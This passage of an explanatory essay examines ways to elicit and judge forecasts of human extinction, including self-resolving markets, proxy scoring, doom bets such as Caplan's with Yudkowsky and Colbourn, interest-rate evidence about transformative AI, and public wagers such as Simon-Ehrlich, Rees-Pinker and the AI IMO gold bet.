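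Honest answers can still be wrong, and Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to look for correct ones. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. In the extinction example this rule would favour "yes", although 70% said no. But people in a worried minority may know that most others disagree with them without knowing anything else that the sceptics don't.

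### Letting a later forecast stand in for the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, prove that paying people to agree doesn't generally make them truthful. A forecaster gains by shading her forecast towards what everyone already believes if the person she is paid to agree with can't see it, and by pushing that person towards a more confident answer if he can.

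The proposed solution is to compare a forecaster with someone who knows much more than she does. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before adding her own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast serves as the outcome for scoring. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs.

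If the previous forecast was *q*₀, hers is *q* and the final one is *r*, she receives

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from 1% to 10%. She gains 0.14 if the final forecast is also 10%, loses 0.07 if later forecasters return it to 1%, and breaks even if it ends at about 4%. Forecasters could still all give the same number regardless of what they know, but they would all earn zero because nobody would improve on anybody else's forecast. They would expect to earn more by being honest.

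The proof that honesty is an equilibrium relies on five assumptions:

- Everyone is fully rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any private information.
- Different private information always leads to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the outcome is given, people's pieces of information are independent of each other.
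- Nobody's information is either nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

The final forecaster also needs to have seen enough later information to dilute the effect of any one report. Srinivasan and colleagues give a limit on how far a forecaster's true belief can differ from the final forecast she expects. Suppose everyone has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Their formula guarantees a difference of less than one percentage point if the final forecaster has 45 clues that the earlier forecaster lacks. The final forecaster needs 149 such clues if they are right only 60% of the time, and 461 if they are right 55% of the time. The clues must be independent, so people who have read the same three articles don't count separately.

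For extinction, the proof's assumption of a common prior is the hardest to defend. Robert Aumann showed that rational people with a common prior can't knowingly continue to hold different probabilities. The XPT participants knowingly continued to disagree, so either they had different priors or they didn't update rationally, and the proof doesn't cover either case.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is also sceptical, describing a market of this kind as "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The market's organisers paid traders according to final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had believed they were betting on the results, so their success isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues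 themselves call empirical tests the most important next step. They also suggest ending the market with a group of trusted forecasters, which would help with manipulation but wouldn't settle which forecasters to trust on extinction.

### Do good guessers make good forecasters?

Organisers can also use intersubjective scores to find talented forecasters without paying anyone to match a consensus. In proxy scoring, people give their own forecasts, and researchers measure the squared distance between each one and the group's combined forecast. The method assumes that the combined forecast has no systematic bias.

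Under that assumption, a proxy score can measure skill better than a real outcome does. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and Ada forecasts 10% and Ben forecasts 40%. One time in ten, the event happens and Ben gets the better Brier score. If the researchers instead compare both with a group forecast of 12%, Ada always gets the better score, but if the group forecast is 35%, Ben always does.

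*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* illustrates this advantage with simulations. In its study of 894 people who made their own forecasts and predicted other people's, intersubjective measures captured skill more efficiently than outcome-based scores.

Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a smaller study in which 175 people repeatedly forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions. When the researchers split the questions into two sets and used proxy scores from one to predict accuracy on the other, the average correlation was 0.44, so proxy scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. They were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

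Past accuracy itself is not always a better guide. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters' Brier-based scores on one set of questions correlated with their scores on another at between 0.36 and 0.75. In data from the Good Judgment Project, of two forecasters, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

These tests covered short periods. The experiment with Brier scoring lasted less than four weeks, the 175 people forecast the 11 events over about three months, and a season of the Good Judgment Project took about nine months. None can show whether someone who predicts a consensus well today will be accurate about 2100, and the consensus may be wrong.

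### Why the best guessers saw less danger

In the XPT, participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If skill at predicting other people's views is a sign of forecasting skill, this is some evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate.

The result could also arise because people often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, Ada believes 10% and Ben believes 0.1%. When asked to guess the median, each starts from their own belief and moves halfway towards the true figure in ratio terms, so Ada guesses 3.2% and Ben guesses 0.32%. They are wrong by the same factor, but Ada's squared error is ten times Ben's. Sceptics could therefore score better without understanding other people any better. The same assumption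 would also explain why the worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

The superforecasters gave the lower estimates, and many of them had years of experience with how other superforecasters think. If this familiarity helped them predict their own group, the link between good guesses and low estimates could partly reflect which group people belonged to.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported no clear link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk, which is weak evidence against the skill explanation. Suppose intersubjective scores had a correlation of 0.4 with low risk estimates and, as in the study of 11 events, 0.44 with accuracy. If skill alone explained both, the correlation between accuracy and low estimates could be as small as 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.18. A study with 169 participants could easily fail to detect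 that.

For now, the XPT result is better evidence about who knew the consensus than about who was right. FRI could learn more by measuring the errors as ratios and checking whether the link holds within each group. The questions that resolve in 2030 will also show whether the people who best predicted their peers' forecasts in 2022 were the most accurate about the events themselves.

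## Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

Unlike intersubjective scoring, a bet needs an outcome that decides who pays. Suppose Ada gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%. They agree that Ben will pay her $90 if it happens and she will pay him $10 if it doesn't. By their own estimates, each expects to gain about $10. But Ada can't benefit from the bet. If extinction doesn't happen, she loses $10, and if it does, Ben won't be alive to pay her and she won't be alive to spend the money. Scoring rules that depend on the outcome have the same problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction.

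The remedy is for the optimist to pay first. Ben gives Ada money now, and she pays back a larger sum if the world is still here at the deadline. If the world ends before then, she has had the use of the money in the meantime.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan sets out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human goals has ended the world by 1 January 2030.

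Under the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. Caplan would therefore win even if an AI disaster killed 99% of humanity, and his heirs could collect if he was among the dead. The two men also agreed to ignore the possibility that an AI is deceiving everyone into thinking that the world still exists.

The bet names AI as the cause of extinction, but Caplan points out that he couldn't collect after an extinction of any kind, so he would have accepted the same odds for all causes together. Yudkowsky hopes to lose, and Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

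### What the price reveals

Two-to-one terms might suggest that Yudkowsky put the risk at 50% or more. That would be right only if money in 2030 were worth as much to him as money in 2017. Let *p* be the chance that the world ends before the deadline and *r* the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The expected repayment, valued in 2017, is

$$\frac{200(1-p)}{(1+r)^{13}}.$$

Setting this equal to the $100 that Caplan paid gives the break-even probability:

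$$p^* = 1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

A pessimist gains from the bet if her own probability is above *p*\*, and an optimist gains if his is below it.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet. Caplan therefore regarded the wager as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

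The optimist also has to consider whether the pessimist will pay. Assuming Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere, his break-even probability would fall from 35% to 28% if he thought there was a 90% chance that Yudkowsky would pay after losing. A pessimist who urgently needs cash may accept the bet without being very pessimistic.

Access to credit can remove belief from her decision altogether. If she borrows $100 from a bank and the world ends, she won't have to repay the bank either. The loan and the bet differ only if humanity survives, when she owes $200 under the bet and $100 plus interest under the loan. If she can borrow at a real rate of 4%, the loan costs her $167 and she should prefer it, even if she is 99% sure of doom. If the cheapest loan costs 8%, she should prefer the bet even if she doesn't believe in doom at all, provided that she wants the cash. (Banks usually want monthly payments,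 which makes the bet somewhat more attractive than this comparison suggests.)

The bet shows little about the optimist's belief either. At a 2% interest rate, Caplan could have put the risk as high as 35% and still accepted the bet. To show that he put it at no more than about 1%, he would have had to offer his $100 for a repayment of about $131. An ordinary loan would have returned $129, and a two-dollar difference is too small to attribute confidently to his views on human extinction.

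### Colbourn and Grilo

In spring 2024 Vasco Grilo made a bet of the same form with Greg Colbourn for a hundred times as much. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would probably cause a catastrophe. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supported that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation.

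The bet therefore depends on one family's survival, not directly on humanity's. Nobody has to pay until the end of 2027, so the bet is still open.

Grilo expected his investments to earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the life of the bet, so he would gain if he received at least 60% of the promised sum on average. He expected to receive 90%. At the same interest rate, Colbourn would break even if the probability of doom were about 40%. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay.

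Critics nevertheless told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet. Doubling €10,000 in under four years amounts to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Someone who could borrow at 10% would owe about €14,200 at the end of 2027 instead of more than €20,000, and neither the loan nor the bet would have to be repaid if everyone died. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and that a bank had already refused him a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose his collateral if prices crashed.

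Another objection was that a pessimist who sets aside €20,000 to guarantee repayment gains nothing from the bet, because he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI directly and kept the rest. Colbourn's plan made sense only if he didn't set the money aside. He expected his risky investments to more than double in value if the world survived, and an investor who is right about that would profit from the bet even with no risk of extinction.

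Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI, not to enjoy his last years. He thought €10,000 given in 2024 would do far more good than €20,000 at the end of 2027, because it might help prevent the catastrophe. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, and would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to develop faster. Some critics objected that if people accept losing terms for the publicity, bets become a worse guide to what people believe. That seems right, although someone who risks €20,000 to make a point probably believes it.

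Trust was a problem for larger bets. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but was told that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't hold up in court. Escrow would stop him from spending the money. An unsecured promise is hardest to trust when it comes from the most convinced pessimists, since someone nearly certain that everyone will die by 2028 has little reason to keep money for a repayment that year. Colbourn relied on his reputation, and the optimists who trusted him may have done so partly because he thought survival was quite likely.

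Colbourn later made another bet, this time with Caplan. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The price is the same as in 2017, but repayment is due in less than four years, which implies a real interest rate of at least 19%. Caplan considers this a much better deal for himself. He adds that a believer in doom should also find it more attractive, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

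Caplan also asks why people who fear AI don't borrow heavily to enjoy the time they have left. The economist Tyler Cowen has similarly asked why they don't act on their beliefs in financial markets. The blog Strange Loop Canon reports two common replies. One is that some of them did, and got rich by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The other is that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. Neither reply fully answers Caplan. Profits on Nvidia shares show that someone expected AI to succeed, not that they expected it to kill anyone, and people can borrow money to spend whether or not markets can price the event.

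A better reply is that few worried people think doom is likely enough for borrowing to pay. Suppose Ada believes there is a 20% chance of doom within 13 years and can borrow at a real rate of 5%. She expects to repay about $1.51 for every dollar she spends now, because she thinks survival is four times as likely as doom. The median AI specialist in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, which gives almost no reason to borrow. Caplan's challenge works mainly against people who think doom is both likely and near, and some of them, like Colbourn, would rather spend money on preventing it.

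### Why markets don't help

A prediction market seems to offer a better price than a bet between two people. Traders buy "yes" shares that pay $1 if an event happens and "no" shares that pay $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 10 cents, the price implies that the event has roughly a 10% chance of happening.

In a market on human extinction, a "yes" share can never pay anyone, so a buyer who plans to hold it until the end should pay nothing for it. A "no" share pays if humanity survives, but only at the deadline. If the deadline is 2100 and the buyer could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, a dollar in 74 years is worth about 23 cents to her now. Her estimate of extinction risk doesn't affect how the share compares with her savings, because both would be useless if everyone died.

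If the "no" share sold for 23 cents, the apparent risk of extinction would be 77%, even though the whole discount came from interest. Real-money trading would probably never start, because somebody would have to put up $1 to create a "yes" share and a "no" share that together are worth only 23 cents. If the platform invested the stakes and paid traders the full return, the "no" share would be worth nearly $1 from the beginning, and the apparent risk would be close to zero whatever the traders believed.

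Speculators can still profit from "yes" shares by selling them to someone more worried. They are then betting on what later traders will think, as in a self-resolving market, rather than on whether humanity will survive.

Long waits are also a problem on sites that pay winnings to charity. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* examines Long Bets, a site that invests the stakes until the bet ends and gives half of the growth to its operator, the Long Now Foundation. Every bet is at even odds, so someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance couldn't sensibly bet on it. If extinction did happen, no charity would be left to receive the winnings.

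Traders using play money lose much less by waiting for a market to resolve, but they also have much less reason to correct a bad price. Manifold's market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* includes a question on whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. The market closes in 2300. The question's price rose from 34% in late April 2025 to 46% in December. The site's counters for the two dates differ by only two traders and 20 units of play money, so very little trading may have moved the price by 12 points.

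This question's rules show one way to handle the outcome in which nobody survives. If every human dies within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated, Manifold will resolve the question "N/A", which cancels the trades. The price is then a forecast for worlds with survivors, which is sensible for a question about Yudkowsky's admission. The same rule wouldn't work for a market on extinction itself, because cancelling the trades if extinction happens would leave "no" as the only possible answer.

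Thin markets are also easy to disturb. Sempere and Lawsen recount how a suspicious poll in July 2017 showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Traders in an election market have a reason to undo such a move, because the market will pay those who were right after the election. In a market on human extinction by 2100, a mistaken price can last for decades, and if it is too low, nobody can profit from holding "yes" shares until the market resolves.

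Betting on events that leave survivors avoids the problem that nobody can collect after extinction. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan himself judges it plausible that one of the listed changes has happened, such as an enormous rise in world output. The winner can collect in most of the futures they disagree about. But Karnofsky could win because of unprecedented prosperity, so the bet provides little information about extinction.

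### Extinction and interest rates

An ordinary bond has the same structure as Caplan's bets. The lender pays first, the borrower repays later, and the debt no longer matters to either of them if everyone has died. If many investors expected extinction, they would demand higher interest. The bond market is also enormous, and its prices are public.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, build their argument on a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

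$$r=\rho+\sigma g.$$

In this equation, *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming little now and more later. (This notation follows the forum post that preceded the paper. The paper uses *σ* for the reciprocal.) *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they might not live to see it.

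Fast growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be rich next year have little reason to save this year. Extinction risk raises them because savings are useless to the dead. Suppose the rate would be *r*₀ without any risk and the hazard rate of extinction is *h*. A lender who is repaid only if humanity survives needs a rate that satisfies

$$(1-h)(1+r)=1+r_0.$$

With *σ* = 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the risk-free starting rate is 3%. The table shows the rate investors would demand if they all held each belief.

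| Belief | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No risk of extinction, 2% growth | 3% |
| 0.013% a year (the XPT superforecasters' 1% by 2100) | 3.01% |
| 0.08% a year (the XPT experts' 6% by 2100) | 3.08% |
| 1% a year | 4.0% |
| 3.3% a year (35% over 13 years) | 6.5% |
| 10% a year | 14.4% |
| No risk of extinction, 30% growth | 31% |

The last row is the paper's example of what a successful AI revolution might do. Real rates have never exceeded 5% in the paper's data.

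Actual rates were far lower. In their forum post, first published in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report that the 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They conclude that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, whether it brought explosive growth or extinction. They add that if the markets were wrong, investors could make money by betting that rates would rise, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to pay for AI safety work.

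But the second and third rows of the table differ by only 0.07 percentage points. Everyday changes in the bond market would hide a difference that small, so low interest rates can't help anyone choose between the XPT's experts and its superforecasters. They are evidence only against the idea that most investors expect extinction or explosive growth soon.

### Do people save less when they expect to die?

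The evidence that growth affects interest rates is fairly good. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose yields measure real rates more directly than those of ordinary bonds. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They found a similar link between interest rates and professional forecasters' growth expectations across 89 countries. The periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to.

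They searched the literature and found "essentially zero" evidence on how existential risk affects real rates, so they rely instead on how individuals respond to news about how long they will live. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study there, correcting people's excessive pessimism about their life expectancy increased their investment in farming. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

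These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They don't show that market prices reflect shared risks, or that people would act on a warning about AI as they do on a medical test result. A few studies found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear conflict was more likely saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider this evidence severely limited.

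Fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can have the opposite effect. People who fear an economic collapse may save more to get through it, which lowers interest rates. Investors' fear of a war that kills a tenth of humanity could therefore partly cancel out the effect of their fear of extinction on interest rates.

### Reasons to distrust the signal

A correct forecaster might be unable to change the price. If Ada is sure the world will end in 2035, she can bet that bonds will fall in value, but she profits only if other investors become frightened while she still has time to spend the money. She could also save less, but it would take something like tens of millions of people doing the same to move world interest rates. Chow and colleagues' suggestion that investors could profit from the market's mistake therefore works better if the mistake is about growth than if it is about extinction.

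Some critics also doubt that people who expect a catastrophe would spend heavily. They might instead focus on the few ways things could still turn out well, and save for the futures in which money will matter. That fits Colbourn's attitude fairly well, although his donation was also a way of spending money now.

Uncertainty complicates the argument about growth. If growth follows a bell curve around *g* with variance *v*, the Ramsey rule becomes

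$$r=\rho+\sigma g-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2v.$$

With *σ* = 1, raising expected growth by two points would normally raise the interest rate by two points. But if AI also made growth uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the final term would cancel that increase, because people would save more in case AI made them poorer.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge one such case, in which growth brings new products that people badly want. An extra dollar may then be as valuable in a rich future as it is today, so people have no reason to stop saving. The prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

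Inequality raises a similar question, because if only the owners of AI companies will become rich, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people's choices count for more in financial markets, and that extinction would affect everybody. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca suggest that the effect on interest rates depends heavily on the details. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when advanced AI arrives will control more of its labour. Competition for that position raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. In his later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to almost zero.

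### Bond prices around new AI models

More recent studies examine how interest rates respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) tracks US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release.

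To check whether this was luck, they measured how yields moved around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. Changes as large as the real ones were unusual for windows of 15 trading days on each side of a date (*p* = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not for 30-day windows (*p* = 0.132).

They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus users' forecast date for general AI moved closer or further away around each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. The other 13 had no significant effect. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen instead, since faster progress should make both explosive growth and AI-caused extinction seem nearer.

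Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, favoured that reading. The revised version considers extreme outcomes, which include both extinction and an abundance so great that money stops mattering. It estimates that if beliefs about these outcomes explained the whole effect, the average release lowered the annual probability investors assigned to them by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases.

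A probability can't fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high. Investors would therefore have had to start with a hazard rate of about 3% a year, or roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction or total abundance within a decade, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and treat the model's assumptions as implausible.

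They also test whether extreme outcomes alone could explain the changes by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so if only the chance of extinction had changed, the prices of two such bonds maturing on the same day should have moved by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, so investors must have also changed their expectations about something else, possibly inflation.

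Several other explanations don't involve extinction. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by three finance researchers, suggests that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth would improve the government's finances. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation. AI might also enrich people who save most of what they earn, and their extra savings would push interest rates down. Nvidia's share price didn't clearly move around the releases, which is odd if they contained major news about the future of AI.

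Daniel Björkegren followed up the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) by comparing closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Under the Ramsey rule, investors could read the rise as fear of catastrophe if they think open models are more dangerous, or as hope for growth if they think open models spread prosperity more widely.

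## Does putting opposing predictions on record hold people to account?

A public forecast has someone's name on it, unlike a bond price, which investors can move without saying what they believe or having to explain the price if it turns out to be wrong. If two opponents forecast the same event differently, the outcome should embarrass one of them more than the other, and everyone can see how that person responds. Four disputes, about metals, pandemics and AI, have gone far enough to show how people respond.

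### Five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. Ehrlich's group chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

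The world's population grew by about 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 without a letter. He told John Tierney, who wrote about the bet for the *New York Times Magazine* in 1990, that Simon was like a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, but he considered this minor compared with the damage people were doing to the planet.

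Simon was partly lucky with the dates. In *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin reports that economists later tried every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them. The periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten independent decades, but they still show that one decade of metal prices was a poor test of whether population growth causes scarcity. A win for Ehrlich would also have been weak evidence of that, and would have shown very little about whether civilisation was in danger.

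In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of fertile cropland per person. Simon refused because the trends mostly measured the state of the environment, and he wanted to bet on human welfare. The two sides never agreed on terms.

### A million casualties

Martin Rees, the UK's Astronomer Royal, first wrote about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002. On the website Long Bets, he predicted that a single act of bioterrorism or "bioerror", meaning an accident with the same effect as an attack, would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings going to charity. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article they wrote together, Rees (2021) says he fervently hoped to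 lose.

Pinker argued that such a specific catastrophe had never happened, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a deadly virus. Rees replied that long periods of improvement can make people overconfident, because rare extreme events account for most of the risk. Long Bets requires equal stakes, so the bet doesn't show how likely either man thought the catastrophe was. Because Rees was betting to make a point, accepting even odds doesn't mean he thought he would probably win.

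COVID-19 then killed far more people than the threshold required. The science writer Matt Ridley counts about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone, and the bet also counted people who needed hospital treatment. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker quickly agreed that Rees would win if it had come from a laboratory.

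When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Although he could easily have claimed victory, he and Rees agreed within days that the virus's origin was too uncertain and postponed the decision. By June, the theory that it came from a laboratory had gained support.

In 2022 they agreed on a new test. According to Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (*Betting men*, 2024) says they took the criterion and deadline from a Metaculus forecasting question. A question there with the same test, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), resolved "no". Its 588 forecasters had together given "yes" a 1% chance.

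The new test could be settled, but it provided almost no evidence about where the virus came from. Ridley went through the 11 agencies and found that most had expressed no view and had little reason to. Suppose the chance of two agencies blaming a laboratory was 5% if the virus came from one, and 0.5% if it didn't. Their silence would then favour a natural origin by only 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1.

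Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win but put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also leaned towards a laboratory origin. Both men therefore believed that the loser of the bet had probably been right. Rees had earlier told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because he feared that finding a culprit would worsen relations between the US and China.

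In January 2025, weeks after the deadline, the CIA said a leak was the more likely origin. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) reports that the agency had "low confidence" in this and no new intelligence. An earlier announcement wouldn't have helped Rees, because the CIA is not a public health agency. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the origin was still unknown and that scientists thought infected animals at a Wuhan market were the most likely source.

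### A gold medal

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer-term prediction on which they could be proved wrong, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano published their forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, using a definition of "hardest" that usually picked problem 6.

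Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would also earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Without a gold medal, Christiano would get 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. These ratios are the Bayes factors, 16/8 and 92/84. Christiano later accepted that readers might reasonably update less, since neither man had studied the question closely.

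In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that Google worked with the contest's organisers while OpenAI reported its own result, and that prediction market traders had thought gold unlikely that year. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up.

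Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, and Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest still counted. The market resolved in December 2025, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the outcome. Christiano lost the exchange, but his 8% forecast was still more than three times that of the superforecasters in the XPT.

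### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The authors risked their reputations by making unusually specific claims about the years before that. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which a later revision raised to 75%. If the pace stayed constant, a milestone set for two years after publication would arrive after about three years at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%.

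In November 2026, Naam graded *AI 2027* much more harshly in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. On real work, Google's systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's at tasks of about 16 minutes after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He concludes that *AI 2027* overstates the length of real-world tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold.

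The scenario's chart used the scale of METR's benchmark tasks, so this comparison partly tests a claim that the scenario didn't make. Naam acknowledges its warning that performance on real work might lag behind. But the estimates he cites put the expected gap at up to tenfold, which is too small to explain most of the discrepancy. The scenario also depends on how AI performs in real research, because it describes companies automating AI research.

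A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so AI would close it in a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than the scenario between June and October 2026. But five months is a short period, and some of his evidence counts against this claim. METR found that Anthropic's internal measure of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to extra spending and other inputs.

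### How losers explain themselves

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts to explain predictions that had failed. Some said the predicted event had almost happened, or that they were only off on timing. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a threat is safer than underestimating it. Experts also said that an outside shock had upset everything, that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, that politics is too unpredictable to test a theory, or that an unlikely event had simply happened. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more convincing than did those whose forecasts had come true.

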